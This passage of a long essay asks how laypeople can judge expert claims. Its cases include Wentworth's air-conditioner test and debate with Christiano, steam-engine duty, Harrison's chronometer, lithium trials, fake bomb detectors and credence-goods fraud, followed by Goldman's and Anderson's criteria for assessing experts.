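The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the flaw exists but thought Wentworth had exaggerated it. He estimated the loss by following the air. Let $T_{\text{in}}$, $T_{\text{out}}$ and $T_{\text{ex}}$ be the temperatures of the room, the outdoor air and the exhaust. Each unit of air that leaves through the hose carries away heat in proportion to $T_{\text{ex}} - T_{\text{in}}$. An equal amount of outdoor air comes in and brings back heat in proportion to $T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}$. The share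 of the cooling that is lost is therefore

$$f = \frac{T_{\text{out}} - T_{\text{in}}}{T_{\text{ex}} - T_{\text{in}}}.$$

Christiano guessed that the exhaust is about 130°F. If it is 90°F outside and 80°F in the room, the loss is $10/50$, or 20 percent. At 100°F outside it rises to 40 percent. The loss is only 6 percent when it is 83°F outside and 80°F inside. Mild conditions like these dominate the official rating, so the test will barely detect the flaw.

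If a single-hose unit loses a share $f$ of its cooling, a unit without the loss cools $1/(1-f)$ times as much. A loss of 20 percent therefore means a gain of 25 percent from adding the second hose, and a loss of 50 percent means a gain of 100 percent. Christiano forecast a loss of 25 to 30 percent when cooling from 90°F to 80°F, which means a gain of 33 to 43 percent. The forecast loss is a little more than his formula gives for an exhaust temperature of 130°F, and would fit one of 113 to 120°F.

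Wentworth used a cruder model. He assumed that a single-hose unit fills the room with equal parts of cold air from the machine and warm air from outside. If the cold air is at 60°F and the outdoor air at 90°F, the room settles at 75°F, 15 degrees below the outdoor temperature. Without the warm air it would settle at 60°F, 30 degrees below, so in this model the second hose doubles the cooling. Wentworth himself thought the assumption that the machine's cold air always has the same temperature was suspect.

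Wentworth first saw Christiano's formula without its derivation and tried to reconstruct one. His reconstruction implied that Christiano had confused the loss with what remains after it, and had reached a plausible number by luck. After Christiano and another commenter explained the reasoning about the air, Wentworth came to regard the formula as basically correct. Although he knew the physics, he needed a few sentences of explanation to recognise that the formula was good.

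### The bedroom test

Wentworth tested his own single-hose unit in a bedroom of roughly 250 square feet. He made a second hose out of cardboard, which was possible because his unit had separate intakes for the two streams. He hung thermometers in the corners, at the middle of each wall and from the ceiling, and put others in the inlet, in the outlet and on the balcony.

The measure he committed to before the test was the difference between the outdoor temperature and the average temperature in the room. He was about 90 percent confident that the second hose would increase this difference by at least 50 percent, and his median prediction was an increase of about 100 percent.

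Both men were wrong, as Wentworth reported in *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* (2022). With the fan on low, the room was 20.6°F cooler than the outdoor air with one hose and 22.7°F cooler with two, a gain of 10 percent. On high, the figures were 18.7°F and 22.2°F, a gain of 19 percent.

In a control run with the air conditioner off, the room still stayed 13.1°F cooler than the outdoor air, which suggested why the gains were so small. Wentworth thought that cooler rooms next door were probably holding the temperature down, and that the bedroom also warmed up slowly. Most of the temperature difference he had measured was therefore due to the building.

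He then compared the room temperatures with the control instead of with the outdoor air. With the fan on high, the machine cooled the room by 2.6°F with one hose and by 5.1°F with two, so the second hose roughly doubled the cooling. Wentworth had not preregistered this analysis but chose it after seeing the results, and it brought them back in line with his original prediction. He told readers to be suspicious of it for that reason, though he still thought it was more accurate.

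A commenter found a problem with it. The control run took place in the evening, when it was 82°F outside, and the other runs took place at 85 to 88°F. If the room with the machine off always stays 13.1°F below the outdoor temperature, the machine accounts for 5.6°F of cooling with one hose and 9.1°F with two. Wentworth called the objection very valid, though he didn't accept that it made the runs incomparable. The size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline:

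| Baseline for the comparison | Gain on low fan | Gain on high fan |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor temperature (preregistered) | 10% | 19% |
| Control run, ignoring the change in outdoor temperature | not reported | about 96% |
| Control run, adjusting for the change in outdoor temperature | about 30% | about 60% |

The adjustment probably goes too far. A bedroom that warms up slowly doesn't follow the outdoor temperature degree for degree over a few hours, so the best figure for the high fan may lie between 60 and 96 percent. But the measurements are too rough to settle the figure. A commenter with experience of such experiments said a building takes about a day to respond to a change, so each run should have lasted longer than that. Even with fairly expensive equipment, he had seen errors of around 1°C (1.8°F), which is more than half of the 2.6°F the machine achieved with one hose.

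Wentworth also put the measured temperatures into Christiano's formula. The exhaust with one hose was 98 to 100°F, far cooler than Christiano had guessed. With the fan on high, the room was at about 66°F and the outdoor air at about 85°F. For an exhaust temperature of 99°F, the formula gives a loss of $19/33$, or about 58 percent, so a second hose should more than double the cooling. Across all the runs, Wentworth's predicted gains ranged from 75 to 180 percent. These predictions give some support to his median guess, but they depend on the formula being right and are not a second measurement of the cooling.

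The formula left out existing air leaks and humidity. A house already leaks air in both directions, and a fan that blows air out of the window partly reduces the other outward leaks, so the extra air coming in may be only about half of the exhaust. Humidity increases the loss, because the machine has to condense the moisture in the incoming air as well as cool it. Christiano's revised estimate for a typical case was a loss of 35 to 40 percent, which corresponds to a gain of 54 to 67 percent from the second hose. He did not think the bedroom test should change anyone's estimate much.

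Christiano was struck that he had missed the point about leaks, since even someone who knows very little about air conditioners can appreciate it once somebody raises it. He connected this with his view that checking is easier than producing. That view was one of the disagreements with Wentworth that continued after the summer, and Wentworth wrote about them again in 2024.

### What the buyers wanted

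Several commenters thought the dispute about efficiency missed the point. One, who had designed consumer products, noted that the single-hose unit had cooled the bedroom to about 66°F when it was over 85°F outside. Most people would be comfortable at that temperature or even a little cold. The machine had met its buyer's needs, so the commenter saw no reason for him to pay more for greater efficiency.

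This overstates the evidence for the machine. The room was at 68.9°F at the end of the control run, so most people would have been comfortable with the air conditioner off. The test doesn't show whether the machine would cool a hot bedroom adequately.

The critics had better evidence about cost. A unit designed for two hoses may need a second fan, more ducting inside the case and a wider window fitting. It may also be noisier and need a bigger box, which costs more to ship. A manufacturer that just added a hose to an existing unit might end up with the worst two-hose model available, which reviewers would then dismiss. A commenter in the Netherlands, where people need air conditioning on only a few days a year, found that 3 of the 694 portable models in a large online shop had two hoses. Buyers who want a two-hose unit can still get one.

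Another commenter knew about the flaw and bought a single-hose unit anyway. It was cheaper, so he could afford it sooner, and he expected to move it every day and wanted only one hose to reconnect. He is only one buyer, but his choice counts against Wentworth's claim about what people would choose if they recognised the problem.

Wentworth answered that a replacement hose costs about 20 dollars at retail, while the whole machine costs 300 to 500 dollars. Even if the manufacturer had to ship the hose separately, adding it could not cost much more than 20 dollars. He thought a second hose would clearly be worth the money unless the improvement was well below 30 percent. He also denied that he was accusing the engineers of stupidity, since leaving out the hose is the profitable choice if buyers can't see the benefit.

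A commenter who had worked on American efficiency rules supported him with a rough calculation. If the second hose adds 30 dollars to a 200-dollar machine, the price goes up by 15 percent. If cooling goes up by 25 percent, a buyer gets more cooling per dollar even if he doesn't care about his electricity bill, and could buy a smaller two-hose unit instead. The calculation doesn't address the concern of a buyer who wants to move the machine every day, but it makes price a weaker explanation for the single hose if the 30 dollars covers the extra fan and ducting.

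Neither side had much evidence about what ordinary buyers know. We'd expect single-hose units to be common in shops and highly rated whether buyers don't notice the flaw or notice it and don't mind.

This one informal test supports only modest conclusions. It used a single machine, an improvised cardboard hose and a room that hardly needed cooling, and Wentworth's attempt a month earlier had run into problems. The second hose helped at both fan speeds, so it probably improves this machine, though by an uncertain amount. The test is even weaker evidence of how common unnoticed flaws are in other products. Wentworth acknowledged beforehand that, because he had cherry-picked the example, success would be only weak evidence for his general view and failure would be stronger evidence against it.

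The test also shows that an evaluator can run a machine, measure it carefully and still get a misleading answer. Wentworth used nine thermometers in the room and wrote down his measure in advance, but his main result mostly reflected the temperature of the building. He needed the control run to discover this, and some knowledge of how buildings warm up to interpret that run. People can judge a machine by running it, without knowing the science behind it, as the people in the eleventh century do when they feel the cold air. But when the benefit is small, or the harm appears somewhere else in the house, the evaluator also needs to know what to measure and what to compare it with.

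The dispute about the buyers is over what people would choose if they understood the airflow, so better thermometers would not settle it. Someone could test this by offering shoppers both kinds of machine at realistic prices, explaining the incoming warm air to half of them, and counting how many in each half pay for the second hose.

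## The case for judging by results

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle argues that the person who makes a thing is not always its best judge. The occupant of a house judges it better than the builder, the captain judges the rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges the feast better than the cook. He is answering the claim that only doctors can assess doctors, and this answer goes further than his remark about people with some medical education. Lane points out that the captain is an expert in another craft, while the dinner guest is no expert at all.

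A user may judge better than the maker because he lives with the result. The occupant finds out in February that the north bedroom is cold, by which time the builder has moved on to another house. The user may also decide what the thing is for. If a guest wants a light supper, even a superb venison pie is the wrong meal, and the cook's knowledge of pastry doesn't change that.

In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey, 1930), Plato's Socrates takes the user's side, though in *Charmides* he argued that only a doctor can recognise a doctor. He says that the excellence of any implement depends on the use it serves, so the flute-player tells the flute-maker which flutes play well, and the maker obeys. The player has knowledge of the flute, while the maker has only a correct belief learned from the player. But the flute-player knows music, so he is closer to Aristotle's captain than to the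 dinner guest. In a note to the passage, Shorey cites a dissenting remark by Coleridge, who thought that people who do things for others generally know more about those things than the people they serve, as a groom knows more about horses than his master.

Coleridge is right about many goods. The occupant of a house feels the cold but doesn't see the asbestos in the ceiling, and a guest may praise an oyster that will make him ill tomorrow. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates imagines a pastry-cook prosecuting a doctor before a jury of children, and expects the doctor to lose. The children can judge the taste of the pastry, but they learn little about their health from it.

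Users therefore need to be able to observe the outcome they care about. Measurement often makes this possible. Shortly after the passage about flutes, Plato recommends measuring, counting and weighing as remedies for misleading appearances.

### Engines judged by their coal

Mine owners in eighteenth-century Britain bought steam engines to pump out floodwater. Nobody could explain how much work an engine ought to get from its coal, and Sadi Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824. But people could measure how much work an engine did. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) describes the usual measure, "duty", as the number of pounds of water an engine raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

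In 1769 the engineer John Smeaton worked out the duty of fifteen engines at Newcastle. *A treatise on the Cornish pumping engine* (Pole, 1844) gives their average as 5.59 million, with a range from 3.22 to 7.44 million. Smeaton also built a small model engine and varied its parts one at a time to find the best arrangement. An engine he built in 1772 reached 9.45 million. James Watt's engine condensed the steam in a separate vessel so the cylinder could stay hot. It reached 18 million at first and later 26 million.

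Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged each mine a third of what it saved on coal. To calculate the saving, both sides had to agree on how much an older engine would have burned. In 1778 a committee tested two older engines at Poldice mine in Cornwall and found a duty of 7.04 million, which Pole says became the standard for payments. A mine owner could then see that the new engine saved coal, even if he didn't know why a separate condenser helped.

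The choice of standard greatly affected the fee. In 1793 seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall averaged a duty of 19.57 million by Pole's account, so they burned 64 percent less coal than the older engines for the same work. But the standard excluded Smeaton's improvements, which had raised duty by 40 or 50 percent. Against an engine with those improvements, the saving, and therefore the fee, would have been about half as large. Boulton and Watt's critics later complained about this. Measuring coal use could not settle which engine was the fair comparison, much as measuring temperature could not settle the right baseline for the single-hose air conditioner.

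Watt's patent expired in 1800, and for some years the Cornish owners neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the duty of each participating engine and put a respected colleague, Joel Lean, in charge. A counter in a locked box recorded the strokes of each pump. Engineers could see which designs did best and copy them. Between 1821 and 1844 the average duty rose from 28 million to more than 50 million, and that of the best engines from 47 million to more than 100 million.

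Some people rejected the Cornish figures on theoretical grounds. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, describes an 1838 article by G. H. Palmer, who relied on the caloric theory that heat was a kind of fluid. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million and concluded that the Cornish figures broke the laws of nature. He was right to demand strong evidence for a surprising claim, but his theory was wrong. By modern figures, a bushel of good coal releases roughly 900 million foot-pounds of heat, so an engine with a duty of 100 million turns only about a ninth of it into work. A mine owner who trusted the coal bills over Palmer's physics would have judged the engines better than Palmer did.

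The Cornish engineers knew a great deal about boilers, valves and pumps, so the investors who read the monthly reports and paid for the engines are a better example of people judging beyond their knowledge. Unlike readers elsewhere, these investors could compare the reports with their own coal bills. Robert Armstrong, who defended the engines of Lancashire, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations". A manufacturer in Manchester who had never seen a Cornish engine at work knew the results only through expert testimony, and had to decide whether to believe Armstrong or Lean.

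### What two voyages proved about a watch

A navigator can find a ship's longitude by comparing local time, which he gets from the sun or stars, with the time on a clock set at a place of known longitude. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so a clock that is four minutes wrong gives a longitude that is one degree wrong. In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method accurate to half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies, which meant a clock could be wrong by about two minutes. People could check whether a clock met that standard without understanding how it worked.

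John Harrison, a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking, submitted a large watch now known as H4. It was tested in 1761 on a voyage from Portsmouth to Jamaica. *Trial of H.4 to Jamaica* puts the largest error allowed for the full reward at 1 minute 54 seconds over about 81 days. H4 lost five seconds, according to the Royal Naval Association's *from wooden clocks to a global royal navy* (2021).

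The five-second figure excludes the watch's regular loss, which was about $2\tfrac{2}{3}$ seconds a day when an observer checked it at Portsmouth. Over 81 days this comes to 216 seconds, nearly twice the limit. A regular loss is harmless, since the navigator can add it back, but the parties must set the daily rate before the voyage, because a maker who chooses it afterwards can make a bad watch look accurate.

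The result also depended on knowing the longitude of Jamaica. Ocean Navigator reports that seamen's manuals from the 1760s misplaced Port Royal by 32 or 52 seconds of time. The figure of five seconds for H4's error is therefore more precise than anyone could have established from such books. But H4 would still have met the standard if its true error had been 52 seconds larger.

The Board of Longitude, which administered the reward, suggested that the watch's accuracy might have been luck and ordered a second trial. It sent the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to find the island's longitude by observing Jupiter's moons. H4 arrived in May 1764 with an error of 39.2 seconds, or 9.8 miles. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?*, the Board confirmed in February 1765 that the watch had met the strictest limit in the 1714 Act. *Second Trial of John Harrison's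 H.4 to the West Indies* reports that Maskelyne's position for the island was wrong by 8.77 miles. Even if the two errors added up, H4 was less than 20 miles out, within the 30 nautical miles the Act allowed.

Success in a second trial is strong evidence against luck. If a poorer watch had an error at the end of each voyage that was normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of five minutes, it would come within two minutes on about three voyages in ten, and on two voyages running about one time in ten. It would come as close as H4 did on both voyages only about one time in 700.

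The Board still did not pay Harrison in full. It would pay half the reward once he had explained how the watch worked, and the rest once other makers could produce watches as good. In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison says he explained the watch on oath to Maskelyne and six men the Board had appointed, and finished on 22 August 1765.

Harrison felt the Board had changed the rules after he had won. He also had reason to distrust Maskelyne, who favoured a rival method based on the moon's position. But the trials had tested one watch on two voyages, and the navy needed many watches that would keep working for years. Harrison might have been the only person who could make one, and even he had taken years to make H4.

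Repairs were another worry. Maskelyne tested H4 on land after Harrison had taken it apart for the explanation, and found that it gained nearly 20 seconds a day from the start. He concluded that nobody could take the watch apart and reassemble it without changing its rate considerably. A captain who knew about a steady gain of 20 seconds a day could correct for it, but if he didn't know, the watch would be 14 minutes wrong after six weeks and the ship would be three and a half degrees of longitude from where he thought it was.

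Knowing how a watch works helps with questions like these. Someone who understands how H4 compensates for heat can predict how it will behave in the Arctic, where it has never been. But the Board could also test some of these predictions by results. It had the watchmaker Larcum Kendall build a copy, which James Cook took on his 1772–1775 voyage and came to trust. After a new Longitude Act in 1774 changed the terms for testing and reward, the Board increasingly relied on trials on land, as Baker, Dunn and colleagues (2025) describe. There, astronomers could check a watch repeatedly at a known longitude.

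The 1714 Act also required the method to be "practicable and useful at sea". The Board could measure the error in seconds, but this phrase didn't specify how many copies had to be made, what they could cost or how many years they had to last, so the two sides could keep arguing over its meaning after two successful voyages.

### A drug that works for reasons nobody has settled

Patients often can't judge a drug by taking it. Many illnesses get better on their own, and others come and go, so a patient who recovers after taking a pill doesn't know what would have happened without it. A randomised trial deals with this by using chance to decide which patients get the drug, then comparing the groups. On average, this makes the groups alike in everything else that affects the illness, including causes that nobody has thought of. If the groups are large enough and one does much better, the drug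 is probably responsible, however it works.

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is a good example. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade first reported its effect on mania in 1949. He had been looking for a poison in the urine of manic patients when he noticed that guinea pigs became calm after he injected them with lithium salts. Researchers have since dropped his theory about a poison, and they still haven't agreed on how lithium works.

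In *Prophylactic Lithium* (1970), Baastrup, Schou and colleagues tested whether lithium prevents relapses in 84 women with bipolar disorder or recurrent depression who had taken it for at least a year. They randomly assigned 45 to stay on lithium and 39 to switch to an identical-looking placebo. Neither the patients nor the psychiatrists who assessed them knew who was taking which. Over five months, 21 of the women on placebo relapsed, and none of those on lithium did.

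Suppose that the tablets made no difference and the 21 relapses fell at random among the 84 women. The chance that all of them would fall in the group without lithium is

$$\frac{\binom{39}{21}}{\binom{84}{21}} \approx \frac{1}{500{,}000{,}000}.$$

A reader who knows no pharmacology can follow this reasoning, but she must trust that the researchers ran the trial as they described it.

The trial left open how much someone gains by starting lithium, because all the women had already been taking it. It compared staying on the drug with suddenly stopping it. Suppes, Baldessarini and colleagues (1991) reviewed studies of people who stopped lithium and found that new episodes, especially of mania, were common in the first months after stopping. Some of the relapses in 1970 may therefore have been a reaction to withdrawal. The result is still good evidence that a patient on lithium should not stop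 abruptly. To measure the benefit of starting it, researchers need a trial with patients who aren't already taking it.

A five-month trial also can't show harm that takes decades to appear. Doctors later learned that lithium can damage the kidneys after many years of use, and they now use blood tests to monitor patients for this.

### Bomb detectors that detected nothing

British sellers marketed the ADE 651 and the GT200 as hand-held explosives detectors. Each had a plastic handle and a swivelling metal aerial that was supposed to turn towards a bomb. Neither contained anything that could detect one. The aerial swung when the operator tilted his hand slightly, often without realising it. Iraqi forces used the ADE 651 at checkpoints, and Thai forces used the GT200 against an insurgency in the south of the country.

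Soldiers and police used these devices for years, and many believed in them. In 2009 the Iraqi general in charge of bomb disposal, Jehad al-Jabiri, told *The New York Times* that he didn't care whether the device worked by magic or by science, as long as it found bombs. This sounds like the argument from results, but the general was wrong. He may not have been an honest judge, since he later went to prison for corruption, but ordinary operators with nothing to gain also trusted the device.

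Their experience at checkpoints gave them little chance to find out. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb, a device that never reacts will be right about the other 9,999. If it misses the bomb, the car drives away, and nobody may ever connect a later explosion with that checkpoint. If the aerial points at a harmless car, the officers search it, find nothing, and can blame a trace of perfume or old gunpowder. An officer who already suspects a driver may tilt the aerial towards the car without meaning to, and a successful search then seems to confirm the device as well as his suspicion.

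Thai scientists ran a proper test of the GT200 in February 2010. They hid a small amount of the explosive C-4 in one of four boxes and asked an operator to find it with the device. They repeated this 20 times, and nobody present during the search knew which box was the right one. The operator chose correctly 4 times. Someone guessing would average 5, and the chance that a guesser scores at least 4 is

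$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^k \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^{20-k} \approx 0.77.$$

A detector that found the right box 60 percent of the time would score 4 or less out of 20 in only about 3 of 10,000 tests. Twenty attempts can't rule out a very slight ability, such as finding the right box 30 percent of the time, but a device that weak would be useless at a checkpoint.

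The organisers could interpret the score without knowing any physics. They only had to know where the explosive was and keep this from the operator. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, had already run a blind test of a similar device called the MOLE in 2002 and found that it did no better than guessing. The Thai or Iraqi authorities could have avoided the whole affair by insisting on such a test before buying, which would have taken only a few boxes and an afternoon.

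An expert could also reach the same verdict by examining the device. A computer scientist at Cambridge examined one of the cards that supposedly tuned the ADE 651 to a particular substance, and found that it held only an anti-theft tag of the kind shops use. An expert could do this direct evaluation in minutes, without any explosives. But a buyer who couldn't read a circuit could still have reached the same verdict from the boxes.

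### When there is no usable result

Sometimes the result comes too late. Builders in the 1950s could see that asbestos resisted fire, but the cancers it causes often appear several decades after a worker breathes in the fibres. An evaluator who waits for such a result will learn of the danger when the material is already in thousands of buildings. An experiment with animals may give an earlier answer, but judging how far it applies to people takes some knowledge of biology.

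Trying something out is also no help if a failure can't be undone. A country choosing its one large dam faces a milder version of the problem Campbell's physicists faced with the warhead. It can look at other dams, but it must decide whether its own valley is similar enough to theirs, and the differences that matter may be in the rock underneath.

In other cases people disagree about what the result should be. A school can report examination marks, but parents may also want it to produce kind or independent adults, and there is no agreed way to measure either. If the school's funding depends on the marks, teachers have a reason to raise them at the expense of other aims. Even "duty", a much simpler measure, could mislead in this way. It recorded how much coal an engine burned, so an engineer whose reputation depended on it had little reason to report that his design wore out its valves.

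The person who pays may also never learn the result, as with credence goods. Economists already distinguished qualities that a buyer can check before buying, such as the style of a dress, from those he discovers by using the product, such as the taste of tinned tuna. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence qualities, using the removal of an appendix as their example. The operation is worthwhile if the appendix is diseased, but the patient will feel much the same afterwards either way.

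The person who diagnoses a problem often also sells the solution, which gives him a chance to cheat the customer. A garage can replace a part that was working, or charge for a part it never replaced. The car runs in either case, and the owner is satisfied. A service can therefore pass Aristotle's test, because its user is content, even when the seller has cheated him.

Economists have measured how often this happens by sending sellers customers whose needs the economists already knew. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues had assistants take 348 taxi rides in Athens. Some posed as locals, some as Greeks from another city and some as foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city, and they were more likely to manipulate the bill for foreigners, who seemed not to know the local fares. A single passenger would have had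 trouble noticing either, since he arrived where he wanted to go, but the researchers could detect both by comparing rides over the same routes.

In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a test patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Switzerland. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with more free appointments were more likely to do so, which suggests that money played a part, although some may have made honest mistakes. In some visits the patient let the dentist know he was better informed about his teeth, but this didn't significantly reduce the unnecessary recommendations. The result may differ from the one in Athens because a passenger who knows the city can recognise a detour, while a patient who has read about his teeth still can't easily contradict a dentist.

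Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) tested computer repair shops in Austria using machines with a part they had deliberately broken. The average bill was about 70 euros, but it rose by more than 80 percent when the customer mentioned that insurance would pay. The fault was the same in both cases, so a harder repair can't explain the extra charges. Most of the difference came from unnecessary parts and hours the shop hadn't worked.

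In these studies, as in the four-box test, the investigators had set or established the right answer before the seller or operator gave his. Ordinary customers can sometimes do something similar. A car owner can have one garage diagnose a fault and pay another to repair it, or take a car he knows is sound for an inspection. But somebody has to know that the car is sound, just as the Swiss researchers needed dentists to establish that their patient needed no treatment. Their test of dentists therefore relied on other dentists whom they had reason to trust.

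## The case for judging the expert instead of the claim

Unlike the researchers in Switzerland, a dental patient often has no expert he already trusts. If one dentist wants to drill a tooth and another advises leaving it alone, the patient has to choose between them before there is any result to judge. Goldman asks whether a novice can justifiably do this while remaining a novice. Plato's argument about doctors implies that he can't, and Hardwig thinks the novice's trust must be blind.

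Dentists can assess a colleague by comparing the colleague's answers with their own, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls "calibration". A novice has no answers of his own to compare. Goldman likens him to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror didn't see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman lists five sources of similar evidence about experts: how they argue, how many other experts agree with them, how the people who certify experts rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right before.

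### Performance in argument

Goldman gives far more weight to whether an expert answers her opponent's objections than to her speed and polish, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses can be quick and smooth without knowing more.

A German television debate shows how hard it is to keep these apart. Thomas Grundmann's *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?* describes a January 2019 episode of the talk show *Anne Will*, broadcast when Germany was arguing about banning diesel cars from cities. The legal limit for nitrogen oxide was 40 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, had published a paper with 113 co-signatories claiming that slightly higher levels could not be toxic. He argued that if they were, regular smokers would die within a few months, because they inhale concentrations a million times higher. His opponent, the epidemiologist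 Heinz-Erich Wichmann, argued awkwardly and cited numbers from many studies.

Köhler came across slightly better, and the debate left the audience baffled. But of the two, only Wichmann did research on nitrogen oxides, and the overwhelming majority of scientists in the field agreed with him. Grundmann concludes that debating skill deserves no substantial weight. One debate is weak evidence for that, and Wichmann did answer his opponent, so the two might have tied on Goldman's stricter test. Still, Köhler's point about smokers takes ten seconds to make and much longer to answer, which gives someone in his position an advantage on television whether or not he is right.

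### How many experts agree

A novice can also count the experts on each side. The value of that count depends on whether the experts reached their opinions independently.

Suppose a town council thinks it as likely as not that the clay under a planned bridge will bear the load. Call this claim $H$. An engineer says that $H$ is true, and engineers like her are four times likelier to say so when it is true than when it is false. Then a second engineer says the same. If $X$ and $Y$ stand for the first and second engineer's assertions, the odds in favour of $H$ become

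$$\frac{P(H \mid X, Y)}{P(\neg H \mid X, Y)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

The council starts at even odds, and the first engineer raises them to 4 to 1, a probability of 4/5. If the second engineer is equally reliable and drilled her own test holes, she multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, a probability of 16/17, or about 94 percent. If she only repeats what the first engineer said, she would have agreed whether or not the clay is sound, so the last fraction is 1 and the probability stays at 4/5.

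Goldman proves that a second opinion adds support only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Someone who repeats the first expert only 40 percent of the time adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. A second engineer who reads the first one's calculations can still add some support. She might agree 90 percent of the time if the clay is sound and 60 percent if it isn't. Her agreement would then multiply the odds that the clay is sound by 1.5, raising the probability from 80 percent to about 86 percent.

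A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose ten engineers say the clay is sound, but nine are repeating the first. Two others, who worked independently and are just as reliable, say it isn't. The odds that the clay is sound are then 4 to 16, a probability of 1/5. Goldman makes a similar point about a guru with slavish followers, and says that creationists would not become more credible by outnumbering evolutionary biologists.

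Goldman discusses the philosopher John Pollock's suggestion that novices should assume that experts reached their views independently unless they have evidence against it. He rejects this because people in the same field are very often influenced by the same teachers or leading figures. A novice needs some reason to think that a second expert ran her own experiment, or checked the first expert's reasoning before accepting it.

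In *When Experts Disagree*, Coady (2006) argues that a dependent opinion can add something, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary relies on an illegitimate assumption. He also argues that novices may, with qualifications, go by how many experts hold each view.

A follower's opinion can help. Suppose the first engineer is equally likely to be competent, and right 80 percent of the time, or to be only guessing. Her word alone then raises the probability that her claim is true from 50 to 65 percent. A colleague has never looked at the clay but has worked with many engineers. He repeats 90 percent of the claims made by competent engineers and 30 percent of those made by guessers. If he repeats her claim, the probability rises to 72.5 percent, because his agreement is evidence that she is competent.

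This case is consistent with the formula above. From the council's perspective, the colleague is more likely to agree if the claim is true, since competent engineers are right more often. But the case shows that "he is only repeating her" isn't enough to dismiss someone's opinion, because the council also has to ask how he chooses whom to repeat.

### Credentials and interests

Goldman treats degrees and professional licences as another form of agreement. Examiners certify a student when she has mastered the methods and accepts the facts they consider fundamental, so a certificate is worth only as much as the examiners' knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was much in doubt, despite their profession's great emphasis on credentials.

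A novice can often find out about an expert's interests more easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38 percent had unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, so the gap need not come from dishonesty. Whatever the cause, a reader learns less from a favourable report if the sponsor's reports are almost never unfavourable.

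A bias that everyone in a field shares is harder to spot. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may all exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and a novice who asks a second researcher from the same field will hear the same exaggeration.

### The eclipse in Santa Fe

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the novice's best source of evidence, but it is not obvious how a novice could use one. To know how often an astronomer has been right, the novice needs the correct answers to questions in astronomy, and those seem to be what he lacks.

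Goldman's solution is that a statement is esoteric or exoteric only relative to someone's position, including their position in time. His example is the statement that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 this was esoteric for ordinary people, who could only guess whether it was true. On that day in 2130, anyone in Santa Fe will be able to find out by going outside, so the statement will have become exoteric even though they have learned no astronomy.

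If an astronomer repeatedly makes statements that a novice can't check at the time, and the statements turn out to be true, the novice can infer that she has some way of knowing that he lacks. The same reasoning works for a mechanic who says which repair will fix a car. Luck is an unlikely explanation when there are many possible answers. Someone who picks a day of the year at random has a 1 in 365 chance of naming the date of an eclipse, and about a 1 in 133,000 chance of doing it twice. Success at simpler forecasts is weaker evidence of expertise, and mathematicians have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing can pass some tests of prediction.

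A track record has an important advantage over the other four sources because the novice checks the answer himself, so he doesn't have to rely on another expert or on a performance that a fraud could imitate. He can also use it to judge other experts. If an astronomer has proved herself this way, the people she trains probably have similar knowledge, and her opinion of other astronomers is worth something too.

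Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally obtain an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses' past. Grundmann thinks track records help in even fewer cases, because they suit fields that make predictions, such as astrophysics and chemistry, but not history or mathematics. Scientists also confirm many predictions in laboratories, with results that a layperson couldn't read. He advises laypeople to first trust science as an institution to select minimally competent people, and then follow the consensus among them. They should withdraw this trust if they learn that the institution has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did under Trofim Lysenko.

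### Anderson's criteria for ordinary citizens

Voters have to judge experts too, because many public policies rest on science that most people can't assess. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that this doesn't undermine democracy, since citizens can judge whom to believe. She assumes only that they have a high school education, can search the web, and can find the information they need in the first few results or in prominent links from them.

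| What the citizen judges | What Anderson tells the citizen to look for |
|---|---|
| Expertise | Position on an eight-step scale that runs from laypeople, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers and leaders in the field |
| Honesty | Conflicts of interest, past fraud, misleading use of data, misrepresentation of opponents |
| Responsibility | Avoiding peer review, repeating refuted claims without answering the refutation, promoting or associating with crackpot theories |
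| Consensus | Surveys of the published research, surveys of experts, reports by leading scientific bodies |

She advises laypeople to suspend judgement until there is a consensus, and then to accept it even if a handful of scientists dissent.

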